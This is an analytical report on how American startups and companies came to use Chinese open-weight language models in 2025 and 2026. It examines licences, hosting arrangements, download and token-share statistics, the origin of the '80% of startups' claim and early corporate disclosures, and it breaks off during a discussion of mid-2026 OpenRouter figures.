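# American startups' use of Chinese open-weight AI models since 2025, and what it means for competition and safety oversight

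## Open-weight models and how their use is measured

Since early 2025, American startups, and later some larger companies, have moved a growing share of their AI work to language models from Chinese developers. The best known are DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, which makes GLM. All four publish many of their models as files that anyone can download, while the leading American laboratories keep the files of their best models private and sell access. The shift matters for competition because the Chinese models usually cost much less, and for safety oversight because a company that has downloaded a model no longer depends on its maker, and the maker no longer sees how the company uses it. Estimates of the shift's size depend heavily on what is counted.

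A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers, and inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

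An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. Users can reach a closed model only through the service of its developer or a licensed partner, usually over an API, which lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get text back. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes a gradient from models nobody outside the developer can use to weights that anyone may download under one licence or another. Many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, which few do. With the weights alone, a company can run and alter a model, but it cannot inspect the training data or rebuild the model from scratch.

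### What a licence may restrict

A developer that publishes weights can still attach conditions to their use. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in 2024 Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 both companies adopted standard permissive licences, Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 and MIT for DeepSeek R1, which allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

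Moonshot AI then brought back some restrictions. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added clause, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The clause started an argument about whether the model still counted as open source, and a contributor raised the question on License-discuss, an open-source licensing mailing list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page goes further, requiring any company that sells access to language models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

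Most startups will not notice this clause, because it exempts internal use, products that embed the model in particular features, and services that only relay requests to models running elsewhere. It applies to hosts, the companies whose servers run a model for others. Interconnected, a technology blog, called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through one service. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, so choosing a different host did not necessarily save a customer money.

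### Four ways to use a Chinese model

An American startup can buy access to a Chinese open-weight model from its developer or from an American host, run the model on its own servers, or retrain it and sell the result under a new name. These options may all start with the same weights, but they differ in who controls the data and the model.

If the startup buys directly from DeepSeek or Moonshot, the developer receives every prompt and answer. The developer can also replace the model with a new version or shut the service off, and it is best placed to notice misuse, such as repeated requests for help with a cyberattack. This is similar to buying a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, except that the developer is Chinese and a customer who loses access can look for another host. Customers of a closed model don't have that fallback. After a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend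 its Claude Fable 5 model on June 12, 2026, customers had to wait until July 1 to use it again (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026).

When an American company hosts a model, the prompts go to that company. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*, points out that model weights do not send anything to China merely because a Chinese company trained them. If an American company runs them on American servers, nothing needs to reach the developer. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, made the same argument in Semafor, saying that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. The host also picks the version, can drop the model, and can monitor how customers use it. The developer cannot recall weights the host already has, though K3's licence gives Moonshot leverage over the host.

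A router is a service that passes requests to many models through one interface. OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway are the two whose statistics are cited most often. Several hosts may offer the same model on a router, and depending on the settings, a request can go to any of them. Choosing a model therefore doesn't determine which country a startup's data goes to, and 一色 advises customers to check which company runs the model and where. The company that operates the router also handles the requests. OpenRouter logs the time, model and size of each one and sorts about 0.25% of prompts by topic, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. Customers who consent to this analysis get a discount.

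A startup that runs the model on its own servers does not share its prompts with the model's developer or a hosting company. Nobody outside the startup can change or withdraw the model, or watch for misuse, so this is the most private option but has the least oversight. The startup also becomes responsible for safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful requests. Any filter that a developer or host would run around the model is missing unless the startup adds one. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, describing a 2026 report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, notes that users also take on security, software updates and legal compliance. Data can still leave a self-hosted system. 一色 observes that an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may reach outside systems in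 ways its operators did not intend if it has network access, whatever country the model comes from.

The last option is post-training, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, product or standard of behaviour. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, announced a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. 一色 reports that within a day a developer found an identifier in Cursor's API traffic that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the link within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that the company should have named the base model from the start. Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May and disclosed it at launch; it reportedly put 85% of the computing effort into its own additional training. Cursor is the deployer, the business that puts a model into a product others use. Cursor and whichever host it uses handle the customer's data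 and are responsible for monitoring, while Cursor decides when the model changes. Customers may not know that the product uses a Chinese model, so a company that bans such models, or wants to test them first, cannot apply its policy if it is unaware of the model.

### Downloads and derivatives

Much of the evidence on open-weight models comes from Hugging Face, the main public library for them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to track about 1,500 language models. Lambert and Brand consider "open-weight" the most precise term because they include any weights on the platform, regardless of licence.

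According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts each request for certain files in a model's folder as a download. By default, the counted file is a small settings file, not the weights. A request for only a description of that file also counts, even though it retrieves no file. The standard figures do not filter out repeat requests by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A thousand downloads could therefore come from a thousand companies, or from one company's automated test that contacts Hugging Face each time a programmer changes some code. The public total also does not show users' countries, so it is weak evidence about American startups in particular.

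Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand note that a company may download a model once, keep the copy, and serve any number of customers from it. Cloud companies also store their own copies, and other sites, such as ModelScope, distribute the files. The count therefore overstates automated tinkering and understates heavy commercial use. It is also weighted towards small models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in the report, whereas DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Trends are affected too, because Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of their data only up to July 2025, so later months may contain jumps that the earlier ones lack.

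They argue in defence that the other usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for the broad question of whether Chinese or American open models lead, since their measures of actual use show the same leader. The correlation is less reassuring for particular companies, because Qwen, with its many small models, leads in downloads, while DeepSeek leads in text processed on OpenRouter.

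Derivatives are published models made by adapting another model's weights. They are better evidence in one respect, because making one takes work. Lambert and Brand find them through a label on Hugging Face that names the parent model. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on personal computers. Spam still got through, and it explains most of a spike in June 2024. The larger problem is that a student's weekend experiment counts as much as a serious product, and a company with a valuable adapted model has strong reason not to upload it. A product like Composer, for example, would add nothing to the count if the company selling it kept the adapted weights private.

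### Tokens, requests and spending

Routers record actual use, measured in tokens. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and developers and hosts also price their models by the token. A group of models' token share is the percentage of all tokens on a named platform that those models process. Aubakirova and colleagues count the tokens in both the prompt and the answer, including any intermediate reasoning, so a model gains share if it writes more per request.

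Router data omits most of the market. It excludes use through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Some of the missing use is of Chinese models, but the gap is probably larger for American ones. OpenAI never led OpenRouter's monthly rankings in the year that JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) examined, and JDN took this as a sign that customers mostly buy from OpenAI directly.

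People who use routers are also unusual. They tend to be developers who want to compare models, and Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* rightly notes that frequent switching is unsurprising among customers of a tool designed to make switching easy. Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists and development teams on OpenRouter as very sensitive to cost, yet they find almost no relation between price and use. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But that comparison includes both strong, expensive models and weak, cheap ones, so it cannot show what customers do when a model of similar quality appears at a fifth of the price.

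In 2025 more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, judging by billing address, and more than half of the use of open models went to roleplay and storytelling. Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens is therefore a poor estimate of their share of American startups' use. Figures for American accounts alone come closer, though a billing address can give the wrong location when a multinational pays for all its offices from one account.

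Free offers can inflate token counts for a few weeks at a time. In February 2026, two coding tools, Kilo Code and Cline, made the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 free to use, which helped raise its token count in the period that Gülen (2026) covered in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. JDN calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic, so giveaways cannot explain the whole rise, although that estimate may not include tokens that a toolmaker pays for on its users' behalf.

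The Chinese share of token use also depends on the total it is measured against. For one week in November 2026, Yicai Global reported 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, on a platform that processed 210 trillion in all. The two national totals seem to cover only the nine most used models. Chinese models account for 85% of those two totals combined but 53% of all tokens on the platform, since some 80 trillion are assigned to neither country. The article also calls these token totals "call volume", which a reader could easily take to mean the number of requests.

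The measures can differ widely even when every number is accurate. In one month, for example, a startup might send long coding jobs to a cheap Chinese model, at 90,000 tokens per request, and short questions to an expensive American one, at 2,000 tokens per request.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model | Cheap model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 90 million | 10 million | 90% |
| Price per million tokens | $0.30 | $10 | |
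| Spending | $27 | $100 | 21% |
| Requests | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% |

In this example, the cheap model accounts for nine tenths of the tokens but only about a fifth of the spending. Real platforms show a similar pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of spending.

Request counts better reflect how often people use a model, but they give a one-word reply the same weight as a long programming task. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). At that ratio, a customer who switched from K2.5 to K3 and made the same number of requests would appear in the token data as twelvefold growth. Models that only sort or score things, rather than write text, inflate request counts instead. Clubic reports that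 these models accounted for almost a third of requests on Vercel's gateway by late 2026.

Spending share, the percentage of money on a named platform that goes to a group of models, is the natural measure of commercial strength. It is partly an estimate, because Vercel multiplies tokens by each developer's published list price, which ignores private discounts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers often pay less than the list price even without such discounts, because repeated text costs less to process the second time. Spending share also leaves out self-hosted use, since that money goes to whoever sells or rents out the machines.

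Spending share also doesn't fully reflect the American developer's loss. If the startup in the example had run all 100 million tokens on the expensive model, it would have paid the developer $1,000. After the switch it pays $100, so the developer loses 90% of its revenue from this customer, even though the Chinese model's spending share is only 21%.

Vercel's figures for open-weight volume and spending cover DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers that serve their own models on its gateway. Read literally, this definition excludes Qwen entirely and Kimi when it runs on an American host, so the figures would mainly describe purchases from the developers themselves. Vercel's figures for past months also change. Its July 2026 edition gave open-weight models 11% of tokens in April, but TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*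 later put Vercel's figure for that month at 13%.

### Surveys and investors' impressions

Surveys can reach companies that run models on their own servers, which routers cannot. They count people or firms, regardless of how much each one uses the models. The startup in the hypothetical month would answer that it uses both models. Token share and customer share also differed in Vercel's data for June 2026, when open-weight models had 29% of tokens but only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production.

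Estimates of open-model use depend heavily on what a survey asks. In Mozilla's survey of more than 1,410 developers, 79% said they used open models somewhere in their work. But only 51% of organisations that had adopted open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models, Business Standard reports. For startups the difference almost disappears. Among companies with 2 to 50 employees, the rates were 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, and the overall gap comes from larger firms. The survey's definition of "open" includes American and European models, so none of these figures is an estimate of Chinese models' use. Mozilla also has an interest in the results. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, arguing for more investment in open models.

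Investors' impressions are the least rigorous evidence, though sometimes the earliest. A venture capitalist hears from founders which models they build on months before anyone publishes usage data. But these are founders who came to pitch, many of them short of cash, and an investor who remarks that most of them use Chinese models rarely says how many founders that covers. People also drop the qualifications when they repeat such remarks. If a quarter of startups use open models and most of that quarter choose Chinese ones, fewer than one startup in four uses a Chinese model, but a careless retelling can turn that into "most startups".

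## 2025: Chinese models become the usual base for open development

In late 2024, open development most often started from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024, and in January 2025 it had 37.4% of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten most used open models, according to Lambert and Brand. The French company Mistral had led before Llama, with 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 all European models together had only 4%. Developers can easily replace one free model with another, and many do when a better one appears.

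### How Llama lost its place

Llama was losing ground before DeepSeek became famous. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and Lambert and Brand say Qwen's rise among derivatives began then. They also put Qwen ahead as early as June 2024, but that was the month of the spam spike, and Meta peaked two months later. According to The Wire China, Alibaba has led Meta in new derivatives per month since the start of 2025.

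DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. With V3, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers to the same question. Both models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so it needs much less computation per token than its size suggests. It also writes out its reasoning, which users can read, before it answers. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) credits DeepSeek with popularising both techniques in open models, though the company didn't invent mixture of experts. Luong also argues that R1 showed Chinese laboratories could come close to the best American ones despite US limits on chip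 exports.

Most startups could not easily run a model as large as R1, but DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller existing Qwen and Llama models, a method called distillation. By late May 2026 the version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen had 24.7 million downloads, nearly as many as R1 itself, so R1's fame helped Qwen as well as DeepSeek. The version based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama had 4.6 million.

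In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Llama 4 did badly with OpenRouter's customers. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and tracked how many kept using it. About 40% of those who started with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, but no monthly group stayed with Llama 4 Maverick at a similar rate. The researchers think this is because users never saw Maverick as the best available model for any valuable task. That may be right, but poor retention alone can't explain Llama 4's poor performance on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's users also tended to leave, though some returned after trying alternatives, and its models still processed more tokens that year than those of any other open-model developer.

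By August 2025 Meta's share in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter series was zero. OpenRouter gave them figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the list, not that people had stopped using Llama. Over the thirteen months to November 2025, Llama models processed almost 4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other developer's open models except DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. Downloads of Llama kept growing, from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, although automated systems that still fetch old models may account for part of the increase.

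Meta's terms and plans gave startups further reasons to look elsewhere. Llama's licence carried restrictions, and users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* attributes the weak showing of American releases in general to restrictive licences and small model sizes. A startup that expects to replace its base model every few months also has to consider whether a successor will be available. Luong cites reports from the second half of 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model, codenamed Avocado, closed. By mid-2026 Meta had pulled back from its open-source strategy, according to Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*.

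Chinese developers kept releasing models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in July 2025, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Open-model use on OpenRouter jumped around the releases of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3. The run of strong Chinese models that summer led Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, to start a campaign for American open models.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. By May 2026 each was the most downloaded model in its size class, and the larger one had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the runner-up. American open models also gained in programming. Chinese models supplied most of the open-model coding tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, but by the last quarter non-Chinese models, including gpt-oss, supplied more than half. Alibaba's advantage was that it offered Qwen models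 for almost every size of machine and updated them often.

### What the download counts show

Lambert and Brand provide the most direct comparison of American and Chinese language models. They cover roughly 1,500 models released after ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and small models that only classify or index text, because these can dominate download figures without indicating much about which language models people build on. Hugging Face supplied historical data for the leading developers up to July 10, 2025, and Lambert and Brand have collected daily totals themselves since then. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

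By this count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. The gap then grew from 23 million to more than 400 million by March 2026. Subtracting each country's largest family shows where it came from:

| Cumulative downloads | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million |
| March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Largest family, March 2026 | 942 million (Qwen) | 476 million (Llama) |
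| All other models, March 2026 | about 208 million | about 247 million |

Downloads of American models also quadrupled in the year that Chinese models took the lead. Without Qwen and Llama, American models were slightly ahead. The Chinese lead in downloads comes from Alibaba, and mainly from its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A model of that size can sort customer emails or run on a laptop, but a startup would not use it in place of the best model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

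Derivatives are better evidence that Chinese models had become the usual base. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen again made up nearly all of this, with 69% of new derivatives. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have pushed the figure up, but Qwen had held at least 40% since May 2025. Llama and Google's Gemma had about a tenth each. Luong estimates that there were over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026, but Alibaba had already claimed more than 170,000 the previous autumn.

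Because small models get far more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand also propose a score that compares a model only with others of its size. They divide its downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release, so a score of 1 means that it matches that model. Some American models scored far higher, including gpt-oss-120b (19 after a week and 20 after six months) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super (17 after a week and 11 after two months). The Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1, although the later GLM-5 reached 20 within a month.

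Lambert and Brand conclude that American models remain relatively popular, even long after release. The scores are probably inflated for recent releases, though, because four of the other nine models in gpt-oss-120b's top ten are Mistral models from 2024, when people downloaded far fewer open models. A low score can also mean only that a model started slowly. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, had the fourth-highest total in its class by late May 2026. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that American developers had stopped wanting American open models. If Lambert and Brand have an interest in the result, it is in showing that American models are losing ground. Their report grew out of The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign, which warns that the United States is about to lose its leadership in AI research to China.

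A second study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), found a much narrower lead for China. The researchers, from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, used Hugging Face's complete internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. They also excluded downloads of any model more than a year old, because software often fetches old models automatically. For example, one widely used program for running language models downloads a small, outdated Meta model every time its developers run their tests.

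Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. More than half of downloads were of models from unaffiliated individuals or from online communities with no home country, many of which repackage other developers' models. The comparison excludes Llama 3.1, Meta's most popular generation, which was released in July 2024, but includes Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3 and R1. A period starting a few weeks earlier might well have put the United States ahead.

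The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a much larger Chinese lead, 44.2% to 27.9% for the United States, using the same project's public dashboard. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which aren't limited to one download per user per day. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also relied on the dashboard when they reported that small Qwen 2.5 models alone had more than 750 million downloads in 2025. Lambert and Brand's total for the entire Qwen family was only 325 million in September of that year. Totals from different projects are therefore not comparable, and the direction of change within each project is a safer guide. The projects agree on that direction, as does Hugging Face (2026), which reports China ahead in both monthly and overall downloads. But all four sources start from Hugging Face's records, so they don't confirm the trend independently.

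None of these counts identifies American users. Research papers list their authors' institutions, so they give some indication of how much that matters. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identifies 157,446 papers, from 21 million scientific articles searched, that used a language model in the research itself. Among papers that used only one family of models, Qwen reached 22% in the first half of 2026, while Llama fell to 8.6% from 12% the year before, which looks like the same displacement. However, after adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that Chinese open models appeared in 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions but only 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, where other open models were twice as common, at 18.5%.

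Evidence about scientists may not apply to startup founders, and "no link to China" covers Europe and India as well as the United States. Still, much of the worldwide growth in Qwen's use may have happened in China, so a global figure could considerably overstate the change in America.

### What people ran on OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues measured use instead of downloads, analyzing more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the year they averaged 13.0%, compared with 13.7% for open models from other countries and about 70% for closed models.

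By those averages, Chinese models had not even overtaken other open models. But among the ten developers whose open models processed the most tokens, the five Chinese developers' models processed 23.3 trillion in total, compared with 10.5 trillion for the other five. This is most likely because the averages count a quiet week in late 2024 the same as a busy week in late 2025, when Chinese models were doing best. Developers outside the top ten may also explain some of the difference.

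In Lambert and Brand's series, also from OpenRouter, the Chinese share rises from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. This is a share of the tokens handled by the top ten open models, so it excludes closed models. If open models handle a third of all tokens and Chinese models handle 70% of that third, the Chinese share of the whole platform is 23%. The top-ten series can also change quickly. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens in the series.

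Use of the models varied by developer. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40 to 60% of Qwen's. For Chinese open models as a group, programming and technology came to 39% and roleplay to 33%. Qwen's 5.6 trillion tokens are therefore better evidence of use in the software industry than DeepSeek's 14.4 trillion, though some startups do sell roleplay apps.

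Aubakirova and colleagues argued that customers were using open models in real products, because use stayed high beyond the first weeks after a release. That is reasonable evidence that people were not just trying the models out, though hobbyists could also have kept using them. They also thought that open models had settled at roughly 30% of tokens, but a year later Chinese models alone had more than half.

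OpenRouter was also much smaller than OpenAI's API. It processed a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October, according to the study's announcement by Aubakirova and Midha. Even with a 30% share of OpenRouter's tokens, Chinese open models there would have processed less than 4% as many tokens as OpenAI's API.

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they judged that its users and selection of models were limited, and that its figures favour models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. They consider their own filtered download counts by far the most reliable measure available, whereas Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models. Each study has co-authors who work for the company that supplied its data. Longpre's team seems right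 about OpenRouter's bias, but downloads are less direct evidence of what American startups run in their products than paid requests are.

### Where "80% of startups" came from

The best-known figure about American startups is an estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, and not a finding from either study. In a passage about entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm, The Economist quoted him in August 2025 as saying there was an 80% chance they were using a Chinese open-source model.

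Casado based this estimate on the founders who pitched to one investment firm, not on a survey, and he did not say how many there were or over what period. His wording, "I'd say 80% chance", suggests an impression given in conversation.

Casado later explained that the 80% applied only to startups that used open models, which were 20 to 30% of new applicants, as ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports. The share of all applicants using Chinese models is then:

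- at the low end, 80% of 20%, or 16%
- at the high end, 80% of 30%, or 24%

So roughly one in five of the startups that pitched used a Chinese model, and about three quarters used no open model. The early misreadings were understandable, since the original sentence sounds like a statement about every startup that pitches. Lambert read it that way in *On China's open source AI trajectory*, on Interconnects, citing it to support his view that most American startups start with Chinese models. He also described it as a remark about the companies in Casado's portfolio, which are a much more select group than the companies that pitch.

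The 80% claim spread more widely than its correction. ciw.news gives the 16 to 24% range in its text, but its subtitle states that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese models. Gradient Flow used the uncorrected figure as its headline. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in Mint by Casado's colleagues, keeps the restriction to users of open models but extends the estimate from founders pitching at a16z to developers worldwide. In November 2026, 数码基础课 published *美国八成AI初创公司用中国开源模型路演是真的吗？*, an AI-generated article which concluded that clear third-party data supported the 80% claim. The data it cited were The Economist's quotation of Casado and a later Chinese news report repeating the same number.

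Casado leads the a16z team that invested in both OpenRouter and Cursor, and the sale of OpenRouter in August 2026 returned more than fifty times the firm's investment, according to Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*. The firm also campaigns for American open models. Anjney Midha, an a16z partner and co-author of the OpenRouter study, called open-source AI "China's game right now" in October 2025 and presented this as a problem for the United States, according to Nolan (2025), in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*. The estimate may still be right, but Casado and a16z had reasons to want people to hear a large number.

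Like the 80%, the 20 to 30% in the correction is an impression, and other evidence suggests it may be low. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) reports a survey by another venture investor in which 70% of teams with AI in production used open models in some capacity. If 80% of those teams had used a Chinese model, the share would be 56%, but this combines two unrelated samples and isn't an estimate of actual use. Casado also may not have counted startups that use an open model only for minor tasks.

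A July 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, produced a similar number. The Wire China reports that up to 82% of respondents were open to using Chinese models if the servers were outside China. This figure measures willingness, and it suggests that many potential customers worried more about where a model ran than about who had trained it.

### The first companies to say so

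Airbnb was the first large American company to attract wide attention for using a Chinese model. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent, and called the model "very good", fast and cheap. Airbnb used thirteen models, according to ciw.news, including OpenAI's latest. Chesky said the company didn't use OpenAI's latest models much in production because faster and cheaper ones were available.

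Airbnb credited the agent with cutting the average time to resolve a customer's problem from nearly three hours to six seconds, and with reducing the need for human support by 15%. Those results reflect the whole system, and nobody outside Airbnb can tell how much Qwen contributed. News reports also mixed in Chesky's separate complaint that ChatGPT was not quite ready for Airbnb, which was about OpenAI's software development kit, the tools for connecting other products to ChatGPT. Airbnb's choice of Qwen therefore shows that a Chinese model was good enough for a high-volume, fairly routine job at a large company, but not that Qwen was the better model in general.

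Around the same time, Chamath Palihapitiya said on a podcast that his investment firm, Social Capital, had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, which he found cheaper and "way more performant" than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also released a tool for customising open models that included eight versions of Qwen, which suggests the company expected its customers to want to build on Qwen.

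Lambert told The Wire China that these examples were "just the tip of the iceberg". He said he had heard of many cases in which the most highly valued American AI startups were beginning to train models on top of Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek, but he did not name the startups. Lambert works on open models and is well placed to hear of such cases, but his account is second-hand, and his campaign benefits if people believe it.

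Some outsiders tried to identify the hidden models from their behaviour. In autumn 2025 users noticed that a new coding model from Cursor sometimes switched to Chinese, and others linked SWE-1.5, a coding model from the San Francisco startup Cognition, to Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Neither Cursor nor Cognition answered The Wire China's questions. Z.ai declined to comment on the rumours, though its head of global operations, Li Zixuan, said the company was tracking a growing number of adapted versions of its models at startups and research laboratories. Switching to Chinese is weak evidence, since any model trained on enough Chinese text might do it. Cursor's admission in March 2026 about a later model, Composer 2, made the earlier suspicions more plausible but did not prove them.

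Startups that build coding tools had a practical reason to use Chinese base models. Beyang Liu, technology chief of Sourcegraph, which makes code search and writing software, said that every competitive open coding model his team had tested traced back to a Chinese laboratory. The summary of his interview in a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) attributes the lack of American alternatives to fear of regulation. This is a familiar argument from a firm that opposes much AI regulation, and it is hard to reconcile with the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, five months earlier. Liu's test results are more useful than this explanation because his company had to choose a model that worked.

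Companies also had reasons not to disclose that they had built on a Chinese model. Nathan Benaich, a London venture capitalist, told The Wire China that government and high-stakes business customers worry about what data went into a model and whether it might behave in ways they don't want. The US government added to those worries in September 2025, when its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek. The models' licences seldom required disclosure, and even Kimi K2's naming rule applied only to very large products.

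## January to November 2026: the rise in American companies' use

The 2025 evidence about American companies consisted mostly of one investor's estimate and what a few executives chose to say. In 2026 journalists obtained OpenRouter figures for American companies alone, which exclude the many users abroad who distort the platform's overall numbers. These figures rose steeply until the summer. However, they cover only use through OpenRouter, and records of what businesses pay for suggest much more modest use.

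### American companies on OpenRouter

The series begins with a July 7, 2026, CNBC article that Human Progress quotes in *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies*. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds a record set in mid-July. *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, relays a second CNBC article, from September.

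| Period | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | CNBC, July |
| Twelve months to early February 2026 | 11% on average | CNBC, July |
| Mid-January 2026 | about 19% | a third of the mid-July figure, following Wallstreetcn |
| Each week from February 8 to early July | above 30%, at most 46% | CNBC, July |
| Mid-July | about 58% | Wallstreetcn, Fortune |
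| Week of September 14 | probably between 57% and 67% | CNBC, September, in Exame |

The early figures are consistent with each other. If the share averaged 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and 11% over the year to February, it must have been around 16% in the later months, so a rise to 19% in mid-January and 30% in February is plausible. Free offers may have raised the share at first, since two coding tools gave away MiniMax M2.5 in February. But the share then stayed above 30% for five months, which is hard to attribute to a promotion.

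The jump in July is harder to explain. CNBC gave 46% as the highest weekly share so far, and AI Central's newsletter, *The Undercut*, dates that peak to June. If both are right, the share rose by 12 points within a few weeks. Two events may have contributed. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in mid-June, and American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline until July 1. AI Central says American firms' use of Chinese models surged during the suspension, but gives no figures for those weeks. A change in how OpenRouter or the journalists counted could also explain part of the jump.

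Wallstreetcn reported that Chinese models briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. This figure probably covers all of OpenRouter's customers, because other reports also put the worldwide share just above 60% that summer. If it covered only American companies, 58% would not have been a record two weeks later.

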